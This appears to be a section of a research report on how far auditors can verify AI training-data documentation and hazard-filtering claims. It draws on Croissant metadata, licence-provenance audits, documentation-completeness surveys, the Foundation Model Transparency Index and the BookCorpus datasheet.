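The specification itself contains faulty digests. A SHA-256 digest is normally written as 64 hexadecimal characters, but both `sha256` values in the specification's first example have only 32, the length of an MD5 digest. A later example has a 40-character value, and another has the word "sha256" where the digest should be. The specification also describes an archive of translated sentences twice, with the same name and size in bytes, but gives a 64-character value once and a 40-character value the other time.

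These are probably copying mistakes in a tutorial, and they do no harm to anyone learning the format, but validation software may not catch mistakes like them. MLCommons' *Croissant* page, which documents the properties as mlcroissant implements them, gives the expected type of `sha256` as text, with no stated length. By that definition, a 32-character string, a web address and the word "sha256" are all acceptable. A program can find the error only if it fetches the file, computes the digest and compares it with the recorded value.

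NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, provides a validator for people who submit datasets. NeurIPS lists four checks:

1. The file is valid JSON.
2. It follows the Croissant schema.
3. The required Responsible AI properties are present.
4. Records load within a reasonable time.

In an earlier version, the loading check passed if one record from each set of records loaded within a minute. This is a good test of whether a stranger could use the dataset. None of the four checks tests whether the description of the processing is true, and the processing property would count as present even if its only content were "we cleaned the data."

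Validation can catch changes that break the structure described in a Croissant file. Al Attrach and colleagues deliberately damaged datasets by removing a file, renaming part of a recording and changing a column name, and mlcroissant detected all three changes. Swapping a filtered text file for an unfiltered one with the same name and columns would leave the structure intact, so only a digest could reveal the swap. Even a correct digest doesn't show that a file was filtered, because a developer can compute one for an unfiltered file just as easily.

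A value can also be valid but wrong. An MLCommons example describes a policy that permits general research use, but its code uses the term for health and biomedical use. Both terms exist in the Data Use Ontology, so a format check would accept either one. It would also accept a Croissant file with the wrong threshold or a link to the wrong source corpus.

### Adoption

Croissant has spread quickly. In February 2026, MLCommons put the number of datasets with Croissant metadata at 700,000. The Open Data Institute, announcing the same version of Croissant, reported more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. The two may have counted at different times, but either figure is far higher than one would expect if dataset creators had to write the files themselves.

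Most Croissant files contain no information about filtering. Hugging Face automatically generates one for every dataset that it can convert to Parquet, a common format for tables. Its example is DuoRC, IBM's set of questions about film plots. The generated file has a name, a licence, a description and a list of columns, but no preprocessing or provenance properties. It describes Hugging Face's converted copy of the data and leaves out the answers column. The description is copied from the dataset's page and breaks off partway, with a link to the rest. If IBM had described a filter further down the page, the Croissant file would not include it. Croissant's adoption figures therefore mostly reflect what hosting websites do, and provide very little evidence of how many creators have documented their filters.

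In 2025, NeurIPS began to require a Croissant file with every dataset submitted to its Datasets and Benchmarks track. Under its *Instruction Guide*, an invalid file could lead to rejection without review. But authors who used one of four recommended websites could download a generated file and submit it. Al Attrach and colleagues found that Hugging Face hosted about two thirds of the public datasets from the 497 papers accepted that year.

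In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced that authors must now add a minimum set of Responsible AI properties themselves, because the recommended websites do not fill them in. The set includes `prov:wasDerivedFrom` for source datasets and `prov:wasGeneratedBy` for the steps that produced the data. Under `prov:wasGeneratedBy`, NeurIPS asks for "cleaning, or filtering steps" to make the processing reproducible.

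For an auditor, this improves on the datasheet because filtering is now part of a required answer in a known place. But an auditor would need a filter's threshold and the exact version of its classifier to reproduce it. In NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for adding the new properties, authors are asked to describe each activity, including filtering, and who or what carried it out. They are also asked for the name and version of any program that generated synthetic data, but not for a filter's threshold, removal count or recall. NeurIPS does not require digests either.

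The rules apply only to datasets that researchers submit to the conference, and researchers whose papers are accepted must make their data public. An AI company that keeps its training corpus private has no such obligation.

### Generating metadata from the files

Al Attrach and colleagues built Croissant Baker for organisations, such as hospitals, that cannot upload their data to a public website. It runs on the organisation's own computers and produces a Croissant file that the organisation may share without sharing the data. The same approach would make it technically possible for an AI company to give an auditor the digests and structure of a private corpus without handing over any text.

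The tool searches a folder, computes a SHA-256 digest and a size for each file, and uses a small program suited to the file's format to read its structure, such as column names, data types and the number of rows. It then assembles a Croissant file and checks it with mlcroissant. Users type in the description, the licence and the Responsible AI properties. An auditor can therefore recompute the values that came from the files and concentrate on questioning the ones a person entered.

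Digests are also quick to compute. On a laptop, the tool processed 9.92 gigabytes of hospital records in 13.3 seconds and 3.67 gigabytes in a different format in 32.2 seconds. At those rates, the laptop would take between four hours and a day to process a corpus of 10 terabytes.

Al Attrach and colleagues tested the tool on 25 datasets from the 2025 conference and compared the results with the Croissant files that authors had submitted. The data types agreed for 97.9% of the 235 fields that appeared in both. This is good evidence that software can describe a dataset's structure accurately. The tool does not try to infer processing history, so the test provides no evidence about it. Al Attrach and colleagues write that datasheets and data cards are still necessary to document how people collected the data.

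No tool could recover a corpus's filtering history from the finished files alone. Suppose one developer filters 3,000 documents out of a corpus of 1,000,000, and another starts with the same remaining 997,000 and never runs a filter. If their files are identical, Croissant Baker will compute the same digests, sizes and row counts for both. The developers would have to type in anything that distinguishes the two corpora.

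The developer doing the filtering could run the tool just before and just after. The two Croissant files would contain digests of both versions, and for supported formats the difference in row counts would give the number of documents removed. An auditor who later had access to both versions could confirm the figures, but that would not show whether the 3,000 removed documents were the hazardous ones. If the developer had deleted the unfiltered corpus, the auditor would have only its digests.

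The list of files can be incomplete too. In one collection, Croissant Baker found 374 files but described only 366, because it includes only files in formats it supports. The other eight were harmless, such as notes and control files. But one of the 25 conference datasets was entirely in an unsupported format, and in a folder of mixed formats, the Croissant file would omit files like those. MIT-LCP's *croissant baker* page also lists options to leave out files by name and to skip validation. An auditor checking whether a filter covered everything would therefore need to compare the Croissant file with a complete listing of the folder and with the files that the training run read.

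## What did the Data Provenance Initiative find when it checked dataset licences?

Software can compute a dataset's digests and row counts, but people have to enter most of the other documentation by hand. Finding out how often they make mistakes requires comparing their entries with a better source. Researchers have done this on a large scale for licences, the terms on which a dataset's creators let other people use it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, has published several audits of AI training data since 2023.

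### How the first audit worked

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 44 popular collections containing 1,858 datasets. All were for fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a general model to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Hazard filtering mostly concerns pretraining data, which this audit did not cover.

The paper's tables name only 38 collections, though their datasets add up to exactly 1,858. Five of the collections contain 1,711 of these datasets, or 92%. One of the five, CommitPackFT, has 277 datasets in 278 languages, so the team apparently counted almost every language as a separate dataset. The team also kept datasets that appeared in more than one collection. One mistake on a page shared by many datasets could therefore count many times in the results.

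For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence they could find in the paper, in the collection, and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a website that linked research papers to code and data). They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself. A licence for the accompanying code did not count, and a Hugging Face label counted only if the dataset's creators had uploaded it. If they found none, they recorded the licence as "unspecified".

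Next, they identified the type of licence and sorted it by whether it allows commercial use, whether users must credit the source, and whether anything made from the data must carry the same terms (share-alike). If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest one on each of these points. Finally, they recorded other facts, such as who created the dataset, for legal teams that wanted to weigh the risk themselves.

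Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to trace the text to its origin, and GPT-4 searched for passages they might have missed. Wikipedia was the most common source. For 7% of the datasets, they could trace the text only to web pages that the creators had not named.

A "wrong" licence in the results is one that differs from the one the audit recorded, which may itself be disputed. Mahari and colleagues stress that they collected licences as the creators reported them, and they assumed that the creators had rights in the data. They also treated OpenAI's terms of use, which prohibit using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms made up 12.3% of the recorded licences, and it is debatable whether the terms bind someone who only downloads the data.

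### How many licences were missing or wrong?

Mahari and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2024 *Nature Machine Intelligence* study that hosting sites omitted more than 70% of licences and had error rates above 50%. MIT News' *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* gave nearly the same figures, saying that more than 70% of the datasets omitted some licensing information and about 50% contained errors. If both are shares of all the datasets, some datasets must have had both problems.

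Readers can calculate several different rates from the preprint's counts for each site. The comparison uses three categories of permitted use (commercial, non-commercial and academic only), plus "unspecified".

| Measure | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site showed no licence, out of all 1,858 datasets | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Site showed no licence, out of the 1,288 for which the audit found one | 68% | 69% | 60% |
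| Site and audit disagreed, out of all 1,858, with "unspecified" as a category | 57% | 65% | 46% |
| Site and audit disagreed, out of datasets for which the site showed a licence | 33% of 519 | 54% of 569 | 14% of 559 |
| Site and audit disagreed, out of datasets for which both gave a licence | 14% of 407 | 34% of 394 | 7% of 512 |

The 70% figure only slightly overstates how often the sites omitted licences. It includes 570 datasets for which the annotators found no licence either, so the sites had none to list. Among the datasets that did have a licence, the sites still left it out between 60% and 69% of the time.

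The 50% figure is harder to trace because Mahari and colleagues do not show how they calculated it. The closest match is the 54% disagreement rate for Hugging Face, which covers only datasets with a licence listed on the site. In more than half of those disagreements, the annotators had found no licence for the data. When both the site and the annotators gave a licence, the two differed about a third of the time on Hugging Face and much less often on other sites. The "error rate" therefore ranges from 7% to 65%, depending on the site and the denominator.

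On GitHub and Hugging Face, most of the errors made datasets look freer to use than they were. This was true of all 58 direct contradictions on GitHub and 124 of the 134 on Hugging Face. Mahari and colleagues attribute this to contributors who mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. On Papers with Code, however, 25 of the 34 contradictions made the dataset look more restricted than the audit found.

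The paper also reports that the three sites were too permissive in 29%, 27% and 16% of cases. These shares are of all 1,858 datasets and include restricted datasets for which the site showed no licence. In 374 of GitHub's 544 cases, the licence was missing, which may mislead people but is different from a false label.

The Data Provenance Initiative's annotators could not determine the licence for 31% of the datasets, even though they had public pages, legal advice and a clear question to answer.

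### The Explorer and the Data Provenance Card

The Initiative published its results in the Data Provenance Explorer, a website where people can search the datasets by licence, language and other properties. Users can also download a Data Provenance Card, an automatically generated summary of the datasets they select. Mahari and colleagues compare it to a bibliography. Someone who merges several datasets can join the datasets' cards, which would be difficult with datasheets written as prose.

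| Group | What the Initiative recorded |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, paper title, description, collection, links to hosting sites |
| Content | Languages, tasks, topics, text lengths, format, date |
| Provenance | Licences, original text sources, creators, attribution, citation and download counts |

None of these fields concerns filtering. Even the date is only the publication date, which sets the latest time the text could have been written but does not show when anyone processed it.

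The dataset topics come closest to being evidence about hazards. GPT-4 listed up to ten topics for each dataset after reading a sample of 100 examples. In the earlier example, where one document in every 1,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including a hazardous document. If a filter removed 90% of the hazardous documents, that chance would fall to about 1%. The absence of virology or explosives from a list of topics would therefore be almost no evidence that a filter had run.

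According to MIT Sloan, the team designed the Explorer mainly for people building models, people creating datasets, and researchers and policymakers who want an overview of the field. The original text sources could still help an auditor a little by showing which datasets contain biomedical papers and so deserve a closer look.

### Web sources and their changing terms

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, which rarely have the kind of licence the first audit looked for. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) instead studied what website owners allow. They examined about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were the largest sources, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. For each domain, they checked the terms of service and robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the parts of the site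 that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not visit. They used archived copies to track monthly changes from January 2016 to April 2024.

In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three corpora came from websites whose robots.txt completely barred at least one major AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024, that share had risen to 5–7% overall, and from under 3% to 20–33% among the largest sources. Websites' terms of service restricted even more text, an estimated 43% of C4, give or take 15 percentage points.

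C4 dates from a crawl in April 2019, before most of these restrictions existed. An accurate record of the owners' wishes from that year would have been outdated by 2024. An auditor cannot tell which period an undated record describes.

Longpre and colleagues also found that many website owners gave crawlers ineffective or contradictory instructions. On 4.5% of websites, robots.txt barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own crawlers, but did not bar ClaudeBot, the crawler that Anthropic documents. The instructions were correctly formatted but had no effect on the crawler the owners presumably wanted to stop. On other websites, the terms of service prohibited crawling but robots.txt allowed it. Both documents came from the website's owner, so a reader has no better source for resolving the contradiction.

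The study mentions content filtering once, when comparing the corpora with what people ask ChatGPT. Longpre and 48 co-authors, a team that specialised in tracing training data, could examine the public corpora and their source websites. They found sexual or otherwise sensitive content on fewer than 1% of C4's largest domains. For GPT-4's training data, they could only cite OpenAI's statement in its technical report that it had filtered out harmful content.

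The Initiative has since extended its work to speech and video. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, 2025) traced the sources, restrictions and geographical origins of datasets in all three media, and reported that the relative coverage of languages and regions had not improved significantly since 2013.

### Licences lost when people reuse data

A dataset may be several steps removed from its original source, and somebody may drop a licence condition at any step. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) at LG AI Research used an AI system to trace these steps for 3,612 datasets, most of them among the most downloaded on Hugging Face. They also traced the models and software used to make the data. The longest chain had 16 steps.

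They scored each item from 1 (highest risk) to 5 (lowest risk) on criteria such as permission to modify the data. To score a whole dataset, they used

R = Σ w(c) × min s(c, d)

where s(c, d) is the score of item d on criterion c, w(c) is the weight of that criterion, and the minimum runs over the dataset and everything used to build it. One risky ancestor is enough to pull down the score. UltraFeedback, for example, has the permissive MIT licence and looked safe for commercial use by itself. With its ancestors included, which range from GPT-4 to Common Crawl, it fell into the highest risk class.

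Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences seemed to permit commercial use, only 605, or 21%, still did after this tracing. The result depends heavily on the scoring rule. Anyone who thinks the law allows training on public web pages would not mark down every dataset derived from Common Crawl, and would get a higher figure. But the calculation shows how much checking only a dataset's own licence can miss.

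Tracing a dataset's sources and tools is difficult even for lawyers. Kim and colleagues gave 216 datasets to five lawyers, whose lists scored 64% against a reference list, compared with 81% for the AI system. Kim and colleagues say the lawyers overlooked more than 35% of the dependencies, which is slightly unfair because the score also falls when someone lists an item that does not belong. The lawyers took about 40 minutes and cost $207 per dataset, while the system took 53 seconds and cost $0.29.

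Jewitt, Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada followed licences further, from datasets to models and then to applications on GitHub (*From Hugging Face to GitHub*, 2025). They found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Only 3.9% of share-alike datasets led to a model with a share-alike licence.

The group's newer study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model and an application, and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. In the chains with a known licence at every stage, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category of restrictive terms survived less than 7% of the time. The study's opening example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model used by 1,656 applications.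 It is labelled Apache-2.0, a permissive licence, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three are share-alike.

The survival figures measure how often licence labels stay the same, which is related to legal compliance but not identical to it. Jewitt and colleagues compared labels, so a permissive label at both ends counts as survival even if the application's developer never looked at the dataset. Many of those matches are probably coincidences, since most applications on GitHub are permissively licensed. Conversely, a developer can sometimes put a different licence on an application's own code and still comply by including the model's terms alongside it.

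A dataset can also have a permissive licence label but lack the licence text and copyright notice that such licences generally require people to pass on. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for both in supply chains where every dataset, model and application had a permissive label. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of 1,015 datasets and 95.8% of 4,077 models. Among the applications, which were on GitHub, 74.2% had both the text and the notice. The difference probably reflects custom more than carelessness, because software developers have had decades to build habits and tools for passing on these documents.

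All three Queen's studies searched code on GitHub to find which applications use a model, but they relied on declarations by the models' publishers to link models to datasets. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues report that 7.1% of Hugging Face models have declared training data. Nobody knows whether the publishers of the other models handle licences better or worse.

### What carries over to hazard filtering

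The Initiative's annotators accepted a licence listed on Hugging Face only if the dataset's creator had put it there. An auditor can apply the same rule to claims about filtering. An auditor who reads "filtered for hazardous content" on a dataset's page should find out who wrote it, and give it little weight unless that person ran the filter or had the records.

The rule matters most when people combine datasets. Suppose another developer takes the filtered corpus from the earlier example, which has 100 hazardous documents among 997,000, and adds 100,000 unfiltered documents, of which one in 1,000 is hazardous, as in the original corpus. The corpus grows by a tenth, but the number of hazardous documents doubles to 200. If the developer copies the old description, the stated recall will still be 90%, although the filter has caught only 900 of the 1,100 hazardous documents, or 82%. A sensible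 precaution would be to extend the worst-ancestor rule that Kim and colleagues apply to licences, and treat the corpus as no better filtered than its least filtered part until someone has checked.

Filtering claims may become inaccurate in a different way from licences, though. People who reuse data have a reason to drop a restrictive licence, because it limits what they can do, but they have a reason to keep a claim that the data is safe, even after it has stopped being true, because it makes the data more attractive. Such a claim is like a permissive licence label, which people readily attach to models whose training data had no licence. This is conjecture, since none of these studies followed filtering claims.

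An auditor who reaches the original source can usually verify a licence but not a hazard filter. A licence exists because the rights owner granted it, so finding the owner's statement normally settles what the licence is. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, is an exception, because it circulated under an MIT licence that whoever applied it had no right to grant. An outsider can still discover that by asking where the books came from and who owns them. For a hazard filter, the original source is the developer's statement that it ran, which could be false. The evidence that could confirm it, such as logs, removed documents and the list of files used in training, is normally inside the company.

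The licence figures don't set a minimum error rate for companies' descriptions of their filters, even though a licence is a simple public fact and a filter is complicated and private. Many of the licence errors came from contributors who were describing other people's data or who confused code with data. A company that describes its own filter has better information and no need to copy from a hosting page, so it could well make fewer honest mistakes. It also has more to gain from a flattering account and is much less likely to be caught. These differences push the error rate in opposite directions, and the licence audits can't show which is stronger.

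It is also unclear what would count as an error in a claim about filtering. Two annotators can usually agree on whether a licence permits commercial use. But if a developer removed 60% of the hazardous documents and wrote "we filtered hazardous content", the statement would be true and many readers would still misunderstand it. Anyone calculating an error rate would first have to decide whether to count such a statement as an error.

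The licence figures therefore do not show how often filtering claims are false, and an auditor should not start by assuming that half of them are. Even for licences, the rate of direct contradictions was five times as high on Hugging Face as on Papers with Code, for the same 1,858 datasets and the same annotators. To estimate the rate for hazard filters, auditors would have to sample developers' claims and check each against the company's logs and data.

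## How often is published documentation incomplete?

Several research groups have counted what published documentation for datasets and models leaves out, which requires no access to a company's records. None set out to study hazard filters, so their results are only indirect evidence about filtering.

A developer can leave documentation incomplete by leaving a field blank or by giving a vague answer, such as "we cleaned and filtered the data". The form may also lack a question about something an auditor wants to know, such as the filter's recall. Counting filled fields reveals only the blanks. Finding vague answers requires judging each answer against a standard, and finding missing questions requires comparing the form with a list of what an auditor needs.

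### Papers that introduce datasets

The most detailed count of blank fields covers academic papers. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) checked whether 602 papers that introduce datasets had information for 30 Croissant fields: ten basic ones, such as the name and licence, and the 20 in the Responsible AI extension. The sample favoured datasets often downloaded from Hugging Face. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every paper and filled in the fields. For 102 of the papers, 22 volunteers then compared the model's answers with the text, with at least three people rating each answer, but nobody checked the answers for the other 500.

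On average, the papers had information for 19.2 of the 30 fields, or 64%. The average was 21.7 for the checked papers and 18.7 for the rest. Nearly a third of that difference comes from one field, which records whether people still update the dataset. All of the checked papers had a value for it, compared with 8% of the rest. The volunteers and the model probably had different ways of recording papers that never mention updates, so the figures for the checked papers are a better guide.

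| Field | Share of the 102 checked papers with information |
|---|---|
| Source of the raw data | 100% |
| Preprocessing (cleaning and formatting) | 94% |
| Manipulation (later changes to the data) | 69% |
| Plan for maintenance and new versions | 51% |
| Collection dates | 26% |
| Licence | 24% |
| Missing data | 13% |

These figures cover only the papers. Arda and colleagues marked a field as empty if the paper did not contain the information, even if the dataset's web page did. This greatly affects the figure for licences, because dataset creators often put them on the web page instead. The Data Provenance Initiative searched web pages as well as papers and found a licence for 69% of its datasets. Some of the information on missing data and collection dates that the papers lack may also be published elsewhere.

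The 94% for preprocessing includes papers that describe almost any cleaning or formatting step, such as resizing photographs. The sample includes datasets for robotics, audio and medicine, and many of their creators had no reason to filter for weapons or pathogens. The share of papers that describe a hazard filter under preprocessing is at most 94% and could easily be close to zero.

The datasets in the sample are also probably better documented than most, because they are largely popular ones whose creators wrote a paper. Many people who upload a dataset to Hugging Face never write about it at length.

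### Disagreement about preprocessing

The volunteers often disagreed about the preprocessing field. Arda and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Preprocessing scored 0.46, one of the lowest values for any field.

Each rater judged whether the text extracted by the model was a correct, partially correct or incorrect account of the paper, so this low score does not mean that the raters doubted what the papers said. If a paper describes five cleaning steps in different sections and the model lists three of them, one rater might call that correct and another partially correct. Neither would know whether the dataset's creators actually carried out the steps.

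A vague paper can therefore get a perfect rating. If the authors wrote only "we cleaned the data" and the model copied it out, the raters should mark the answer as correct. The survey can detect blank fields in papers, but not answers too vague to be useful.

Raters agreed much more about fields that were usually blank. Agreement reached 0.93 for the field on imputation (filling gaps in data with estimates), because few papers mention it and raters could easily see that. Counts of blanks are therefore more reliable than judgements about long written answers. Arda and colleagues suggest that more precise field definitions would help.

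Seeing the model's answer first may also have swayed the raters. Arda and colleagues tested this by having people recheck ten papers, starting from answers by a different model, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's score on those papers rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. People apparently tend to accept the answer they are shown if it is reasonable. If the raters accepted some answers that the papers did not support, the true share of papers with information on preprocessing would be a little below 94%.

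An auditor might still want a language model to search thousands of papers for descriptions of filters. The best of the 24 systems that Arda and colleagues tested scored 0.709 out of 1 across all fields. When raters found fault with one of the original answers, it was usually because the answer was incomplete (43.0%) or in the wrong field (19.5%), while invented information accounted for 9.7%. An auditor who uses such a system should therefore search every field for a filter, and read the paper itself before concluding that it describes none.

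Older surveys are of limited use for judging documentation today. In 2024, Yang and colleagues published a large-scale analysis of dataset cards on Hugging Face, and Wu and colleagues published a review of how people manage datasets from NeurIPS papers. Both came out before NeurIPS began to require Croissant files. Users also created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025, so most of the datasets on the site are probably newer than both surveys.

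### Bills of materials for AI models

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. If someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can check its lists to see which of its programs are affected. An AI bill of materials extends this idea to models. It is a machine-readable record that lists a model's identity, licence, datasets and known limitations, and links to related documents.

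Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured how much of this information is available on Hugging Face. From records of 2,942,466 public models, they selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and generated a bill of materials for each, using a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool fills in what it can from the model's page and files, then scores the bill's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31.

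Dataset information appeared in 38,542 of the bills, or 39.35%. The share was 64.93% for models with a link to a research paper and 35.35% for the others. The overall share is far above the 7.1% that Jewitt and colleagues reported for Hugging Face models. The download threshold probably explains much of the difference, since publishers have more reason to document models that people use.

The 39.35% figure overstates how often documentation is useful for checking hazard filtering, because the dataset information in a bill may be little more than a dataset's name. An auditor could look up the named dataset and read its card, but would not learn whether the model's publisher filtered the data again before training. In the other 60% of cases, the auditor would not know which dataset to look up.

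Some of the study's other results probably reflect the tool more than what publishers documented. None of the 97,940 bills contained information about training, intended use, ethical considerations or evaluation metrics. Yet at least one publisher had very likely described a model's intended use, a standard topic in model documentation. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have influenced which fields appeared. These zeros are therefore weak evidence that publishers left the information out.

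In the same study, nearly every bill had a model description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained anything beyond placeholder text. The tool may have inserted some of the placeholders itself. Even so, a count of filled fields alone would have shown almost complete coverage. Erfan and colleagues checked only the descriptions for placeholders, so many of the 38,542 bills with dataset information could also contain only placeholders there.

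### What leading developers disclose

Most models on Hugging Face come from researchers, hobbyists and small companies, but the models that worry auditors most come from a few large developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores these developers on what they make public about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time.

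Companies scored an average of 40.69 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. According to the project's website, 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. The fall in the average exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers made many questions stricter and kept only nine unchanged. But some companies clearly did disclose less. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens, in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

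Companies disclosed less about the properties of their training data than about any other major topic, averaging 15% on five questions. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on all five. Two of these questions are particularly relevant to an auditor because they cover whether a third party has direct access to the data and whether the description is detailed enough for an outsider to replicate the data. Three further questions cover which data processing methods the company used, the purpose of each method, and how the company implemented it.

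| Company | Data processing (out of 3) | Third-party access and replicability (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 3 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Writer | 1 to 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Google | 1 to 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 0 to 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 |

Wan and colleagues left data processing out of their published breakdown by topic, so the table gives a range wherever their other figures do not determine the score. For example, xAI's points on other topics add up to its total of 14, so it scored zero for data processing. Eight of AI21 Labs' points are missing from the breakdown. At most six of them can come from other topics, so at least two must be for data processing.

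IBM is the only company that certainly earned a point for third-party access to its training data. Of the other 12 companies, Writer earned at most one of the two points for access and replicability, and the remaining 11 earned neither. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect most leading developers' training data or rebuild it from the published description.

### How graders treated a vague answer

Unlike the other surveys, the index has graders who judge whether an answer says enough. For example, one question in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* is how Anthropic processes its data. The documentation for its Claude 4 models mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods during the training process, including deduplication and classification". The graders gave this no points because "including" leaves it unclear whether the list is complete, and because "cleaning" and "filtering"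 can each cover many different steps.

The graders were right to be strict, because "classification" could mean a classifier that removes instructions for making nerve agents or one that removes badly written web pages. A survey that only counted filled-in fields would have recorded the answer as complete. Anthropic still refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods" in its description of the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5.

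OpenAI received a zero for a similar answer to a different question. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the answer about how the company acquires data describes "diverse datasets" and then gives examples, again introduced by "including".

To earn the point for processing methods, a company has to disclose all of them. This rule helps auditors interpret omissions. If a list of processing steps is presented as complete and has no hazard filter, either the company did not use one or the list is wrong. An auditor cannot conclude this from a list of examples.

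Under the same rule, however, a developer could publish a full account of its hazard filter and still receive no point for methods because it kept its other processing steps secret. A zero in the table therefore does not show that a company has published nothing about hazard filtering.

Anthropic answered that the purpose of each method and how it was implemented are proprietary. It gave the same kind of answer to 27 of the 100 questions. Google declined to answer some questions about training data because of the risk of data poisoning. For an auditor, an explicit refusal is a little better than a blank, because it suggests that the company has the information and could provide it in confidence, whereas a blank may mean that nobody recorded it.

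### Blanks that searching or asking can fill

Some apparent gaps exist only because the researchers missed published information. For the six companies that submitted no report, Wan and colleagues searched public documents both by hand and with an AI agent, then combined the results. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 questions per company and missed information that people had found on eight. But it added information on at most one question per company about training data, computing power and the other resources that go into a model, so the zeros on data processing are unlikely to be oversights.

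Asking companies directly made a larger difference. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not, and they were the only ones to earn any points on 59% of the questions about training data and other resources. Wan and colleagues attribute this mainly to information that was not public before. Part of the gap is probably due to selection, since a secretive company is less likely to agree to write a report. But the results suggest that some developers have usable records and will share them when asked specific questions.

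The researchers also let companies respond to their initial scores, which raised scores by 9.71 points on average and AI21 Labs' score by 19. An auditor who relied only on published documents would miss whatever companies are willing to add when contacted.

### Questions missing from the surveys

IBM earned all 34 points for training data, computing power and other resources, and its total of 95 is the highest in the index's history. Even these scores do not show whether IBM filtered its training data for hazards, because none of the 34 questions is specifically about that.

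Stanford CRFM's example of a full answer on processing methods lists six steps: removing leftover web code, removing duplicates, keeping only English text, removing child sexual abuse imagery, removing text that overlaps with test questions, and splitting the text into tokens. A company that gave this answer truthfully would earn the point without having filtered out anything about weapons, pathogens or cyberattacks. Stanford CRFM lists removing "toxic data" among the possible purposes of a processing step, but that term usually means abusive or hateful text. One sample answer to the question on implementation is a classifier trained on Wikipedia, with no threshold or error rate.

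The index's questions about how well safety measures work cover only measures that a company applies after pretraining, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. Three of the 13 companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) earned the point for publishing such results. A developer that filtered its pretraining data and published the filter's recall would not earn that point.

The other two surveys have the same limitation. Arda and colleagues counted Croissant fields, and the OWASP tool checks for its own set of fields, but neither set has a place to record a filter's threshold or recall. A developer could fill in every field and an auditor would still not know how much hazardous material had reached the model.

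## How often has documentation proved wrong?

No published study appears to have measured how often statements about filtering are wrong. Even complete documentation can be wrong, and the surest way to check it is to compare it with the dataset. Researchers have done this for several well-known datasets, and in each case the data differed from what a reader would have expected.

Some of the statements were false, such as a book count that included thousands of duplicates. Others were true but misleading, as when a developer named a filter without saying how much it had missed.

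### Duplicate and shortened books in BookCorpus

Researchers in Toronto and at MIT introduced BookCorpus in 2014, and OpenAI and Google later used it to train their GPT and BERT models. Its creators described it in one paragraph and six summary statistics. They wrote that it had 11,038 free books and that they included only books of more than 20,000 words to "filter out perhaps noisier shorter stories".

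*Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) is a datasheet for the corpus, written seven years later. The creators had stopped distributing the corpus by then, but a security flaw in their website still let people download the files. Bandy and Vincent reported the flaw to the creators and compared the files with the description.

Bandy and Vincent found at most 7,185 different books. The other 3,853 were extra copies, usually in the folder of another genre. They also found 98 empty files, and 655 files, about 6%, broke the stated length rule because they had fewer than 20,000 words. They suspect that many of these had lost part of their text. The creators may therefore have applied the rule correctly to complete books and damaged the files afterwards. If so, an auditor who tested only the length filter would have missed the fault, because it came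 from a later step.

The creators distributed the corpus both as two large files of sentences and as one file per book. The published totals of 984,846,357 words and 74,004,228 sentences exactly matched the sentence files, but the book files contained about 173 million fewer words, a gap that Bandy and Vincent could not fully explain. An accurate count for one copy of a corpus is therefore weak evidence about another copy.

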